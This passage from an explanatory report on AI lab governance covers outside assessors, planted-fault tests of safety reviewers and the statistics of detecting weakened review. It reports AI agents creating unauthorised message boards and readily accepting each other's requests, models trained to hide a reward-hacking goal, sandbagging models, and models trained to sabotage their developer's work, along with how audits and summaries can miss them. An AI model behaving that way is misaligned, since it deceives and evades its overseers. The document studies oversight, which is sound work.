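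Whoever chooses the assessor, a second one should repeat some of the work. Suppose an assessor would gain $200,000 in future work by pleasing a developer but lose $2 million if caught in a false report. A dishonest assessor would then gain on average only if the chance of getting caught were below 10%. Repeating a fifth of the tests, chosen at random, might be enough to deter it, if the repeats reliably exposed false results. Repeating tests won't catch an honest mistake that both assessors make, and the calculation works only if a damaged reputation costs an assessor business.

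### Why outsiders need informed insiders

An outside assessor often needs someone inside the company to explain what to look for. At OpenAI, several researchers told METR that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. Another said OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some situations, which might explain why they accepted each other's requests so readily. Both facts raise questions for a later investigation, but METR couldn't pursue them under its agreement. Without such help, outsiders can misread even simple things. The assessors first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

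METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report also depended on insiders, because it used estimates that the company's own staff had written down. If the staff had recorded only the public wording, METR would have had much less to compare that wording with.

Outside assessment is therefore a poor replacement for an internal safety team. If the company closed the biologist's team and hired an assessor for five days, she would ask for the filter's test results, and the engineers would truthfully show her that it blocks 98% of dangerous questions. The biologist would have told her to try splitting a question into pieces, but he would be gone. She might think of it herself, but she would have a dozen other things to check in those five days.

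Staff also have to feel safe talking to the outside assessor. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact at the company, five weeks after METR published its report. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor. The assessor should therefore choose whom to interview, speak to them without a manager in the room, and keep their names out of the report. She should also be able to interview people who have recently left, and the company should release them in writing from any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from answering.

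## Testing whether challenge still works

A board may like the answers to the five questions about a reorganisation and still not know whether objections change decisions. The biologist from the earlier example could still run his tests, report to someone outside the model team and appeal without affecting the outcome. To find out whether objections have an effect, the board can track what happens to them in ordinary work and give reviewers cases with faults it already knows about.

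### Five measures and what they can hide

A company can collect all five of these measures cheaply, but each can mislead in both directions:

| Measure | What a reassuring figure can hide | Innocent causes of a worrying figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reviews that changed a plan | Trivial changes | Builders fixed the faults before the review |
| Objections overruled with written reasons | Reviewers who raise only what management will accept | A reviewer who objects to nearly everything |
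| Days allowed for review | Days without the final model or enough computing power | Small updates that need little testing |
| Concerns first raised by outsiders | Outsiders with too little access to find anything | Outsiders with unusually wide access |
| Departures among challengers | Reviewers who stay but have stopped objecting | Better-paid jobs elsewhere |

Careful definitions remove some of these problems. A review should count as changing a plan only if the builders then altered the model, a safeguard, a limit or the release date. The review period should start when the reviewer has the final model and can test it properly. If the biologist gets ten days but the engineers replace the model on the eighth, he has only two days to test the model that will ship. The number of overruled objections should be reported with the total number raised, because three out of four means something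 very different from three out of 40.

A year with no objections can mean that the builders did good work or that the reviewers have stopped challenging them. The reviewer in the earlier example wrongly blocks 10% of safe releases. If all 20 of a year's releases were safe, he would have about a 12% chance of raising no objections (0.9<sup>20</sup>). A reviewer who has given up never objects, so a year without objections is about eight times as likely with him as with an active reviewer when every release is safe. This is a reason to investigate but not proof, because reviewers who give up may be rare, and a more accurate reviewer would raise fewer false alarms.

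A company can learn from concerns that outsiders raise first, but only if it checks whether insiders missed the problem or kept it to themselves. METR's complaint about the wording of Anthropic's risk report, for example, would be evidence of a failure to detect problems only if nobody inside had noticed the same thing. If somebody had, the company should find out why it kept the wording anyway.

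Departures are hard to interpret because safety teams are small. In a team of 12 where each person has a 15% chance of leaving in a normal year, four or more will leave by chance about one year in 11. The board should compare the team's departure rate with turnover among the builders and have someone other than the team's managers interview the people who left.

Tying bonuses to any of these figures would be a mistake. If the head of the model team were paid according to how many reviews changed her plans, she could leave an easy fault in each plan for the biologist to find.

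### Planting faults

A planted fault is a flaw that a tester deliberately puts into a case before giving it to reviewers who don't know about it. The tester knows the flaw is there, so a reviewer who doesn't report it has either missed it or kept quiet. To test the biologist, internal auditors might ask an engineer from another team to weaken the filter in a copy of the model so that it lets through dangerous questions in Portuguese. They would then give the biologist the copy to review as if it were an ordinary case.

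Some cases should have no planted fault, because otherwise a reviewer who objects to everything will get a perfect score. The model team shouldn't know which cases are tests, because someone might warn the biologist. The company should tell staff that it runs such tests, but not when. If the auditors plant a fault in a real release, one of them needs the power to stop the launch in case nobody finds the fault.

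The auditors should also track what happens to each fault after a reviewer finds it. Suppose reviewers notice 17 of 20 planted faults and report 16, but their managers pass only seven to the chief executive, who acts on six. The reviewers have found 85% of the faults, but the company has acted on only 30%. Training the reviewers more would help little, because their managers don't pass on most of the warnings.

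### Anthropic's hidden-objective test

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind on an AI model in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue the goal of exploiting flaws in how its training scored its answers, and then trained it to hide that goal. Four teams of researchers who didn't know the goal investigated the model with various auditing tools, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

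This shows that skilled auditors can find a fault that a model has learned to hide. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would, since three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 95%. The teams couldn't try again once they knew the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a similar test with models that deliberately underperformed, had only one team of auditors, so it gave no detection rate.

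Anthropic then replaced the human teams with AI agents, which researchers can restart from scratch as often as they like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. The agents tended to fixate on their early ideas, and combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had developed the agents on the same model that it used to test them, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

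Sheshadri and colleagues extended the method to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An investigating agent questioned each model and had ten guesses at its planted behaviour. The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22% with the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. A company could therefore appear to double its detection rate with the same reviewers by planting faults that were easier to find than the previous year's.

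The agents also did slightly worse when they could read summaries of another auditing tool's conversations with the model. They succeeded in 31% of runs with the summaries and 36% without. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. People may behave differently, but an embedded reviewer who starts from the builders' test results could make the same mistake.

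In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two that were not saboteurs. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model. A researcher who normally does this job at Anthropic then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

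The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost it when condensing thousands of them into a report. The researcher found the evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations himself. A board that sees only summaries could miss serious faults in the same way, so directors should sometimes ask for the underlying evidence.

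The test was fairly easy because the saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide what they did. The researcher wrote that he "would try hard to block broad deployment" of the saboteurs, but the experiment tested only detection, not whether he would have succeeded.

### What 20 planted faults can show

A test with only 20 planted faults may not show whether a reorganisation has weakened review. Suppose reviewers find 17 of 20 faults before the reorganisation and 14 of 20 after it, so their detection rate falls from 85% to 70%. The 95% interval for the second rate, meaning the range of true rates reasonably consistent with finding 14, is roughly 48% to 85%, which only just reaches the earlier result. The first rate is also uncertain, with an interval of about 64% to 95%.

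The reviewers missed nine of the 40 faults in total. If the reorganisation made no difference and chance alone decided which nine they missed, six or more of those misses would fall in the second period about 23% of the time. For the board to rule out chance by the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, the reviewers would have had to find ten or fewer faults in the second period.

The number of faults needed depends on how large a fall the board wants to detect. For a true fall from 85% to 70%, the standard formula gives

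*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ (0.85 − 0.70)² ≈ 118

faults in each period. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% power). With only 20 faults in each period, that chance is about 20%. Larger falls are much easier to detect:

| True detection rate after a fall from 85% | Faults needed in each period |
|---|---|
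| 80% | About 900 |
| 70% | About 118 |
| 60% | About 47 |
| 50% | About 25 |

Planting 118 faults in six months would mean four to five a week, leaving reviewers little time for real work. Planting twenty is more realistic, but that would reliably reveal only a collapse in the share of faults reviewers catch.

The calculation also assumes that the two sets of faults are equally hard to find and that the chance of finding each fault is independent of whether the others are found. The auditors can meet the first condition by preparing all 40 faults in advance and choosing at random which to use in each period. The second condition often fails. If five of the faults are versions of the biologist's split question, a reviewer who knows the trick will probably find all five, so they provide little more information than one.

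The board can't tell from results of 17 and 14 whether the reorganisation weakened challenge. They are consistent with anything from a fall of about 39 percentage points in the detection rate to a rise of about 11. A board that started with no opinion about the detection rates should now think there is roughly an 85% chance that detection has got worse. That is enough to justify a modest precaution, such as a second reviewer for high-risk releases, but it is weak grounds for reversing the reorganisation or blaming anyone.

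The six missed faults may be more informative than the percentage. If four of them involved weaknesses that appeared in both the biological and the cybersecurity tests, and the company had just put those tests under different managers, that change would be a plausible cause for the board to investigate. A single miss can also matter a great deal if the fault would have let an amateur make a weapon.

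Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. Reviewers who miss 14% of faults would still find all 20 about one time in 20.

### What AI labs publish

The newest independent rating of AI labs' governance is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered public evidence on nine companies and sent them a survey, which five answered. Outside experts then graded the companies. For governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral got Fs.

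These grades cover company structure and whistleblowing, so they are only a rough guide to whether objections change releases. The survey had a question with a roughly numerical answer for only one of the five measures, the days allowed for review. Two companies said the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before a release was more than two weeks. A typical tester may have had much less, and the question didn't cover the companies' own reviewers. Google DeepMind also said it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety tests.

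The index has no indicator for how often reviews change plans or leaders overrule objections. Outsiders can learn of individual cases, such as OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but can't calculate a rate from them. They also can't reliably count the concerns that outside testers raise first, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say over which of the testers' findings go into their reports on a model. The institute's evidence on departures and retaliation comes largely from news stories and court cases.

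The Future of Life Institute came closest to measuring whether challenge works in its assessment of whistleblowing. It looked for regular figures on the outcomes of reports, investigation times, appeals, retaliation and the satisfaction of people who reported. All nine companies scored 0 out of 10, but the institute gave a 0 whenever it had no information, so some companies may collect these figures privately. California already requires large developers to tell their directors about internal reports every quarter, so those companies should at least be able to publish the number of reports and their outcomes. The institute credits Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens, among others, with being open about their whistleblowing systems.

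Written policies can be a poor guide to practice. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, but Meta described its own in the survey and scored 4.7 out of 10 for quality, not far below OpenAI's 5.4. Meta had also obtained an emergency ruling that stopped a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The institute suggests a better test, in which at least 70% of staff agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A board could run this survey before and after a reorganisation, and with hundreds of staff the results would be much more precise than those from 20 planted faults. But the survey would not show whether anyone acts on the concerns staff raise.

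The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's reorganisation and the dismissal of its three safety researchers. OpenAI's C therefore reflects none of these events. The index appears twice a year, and the next edition should be the first to cover them.
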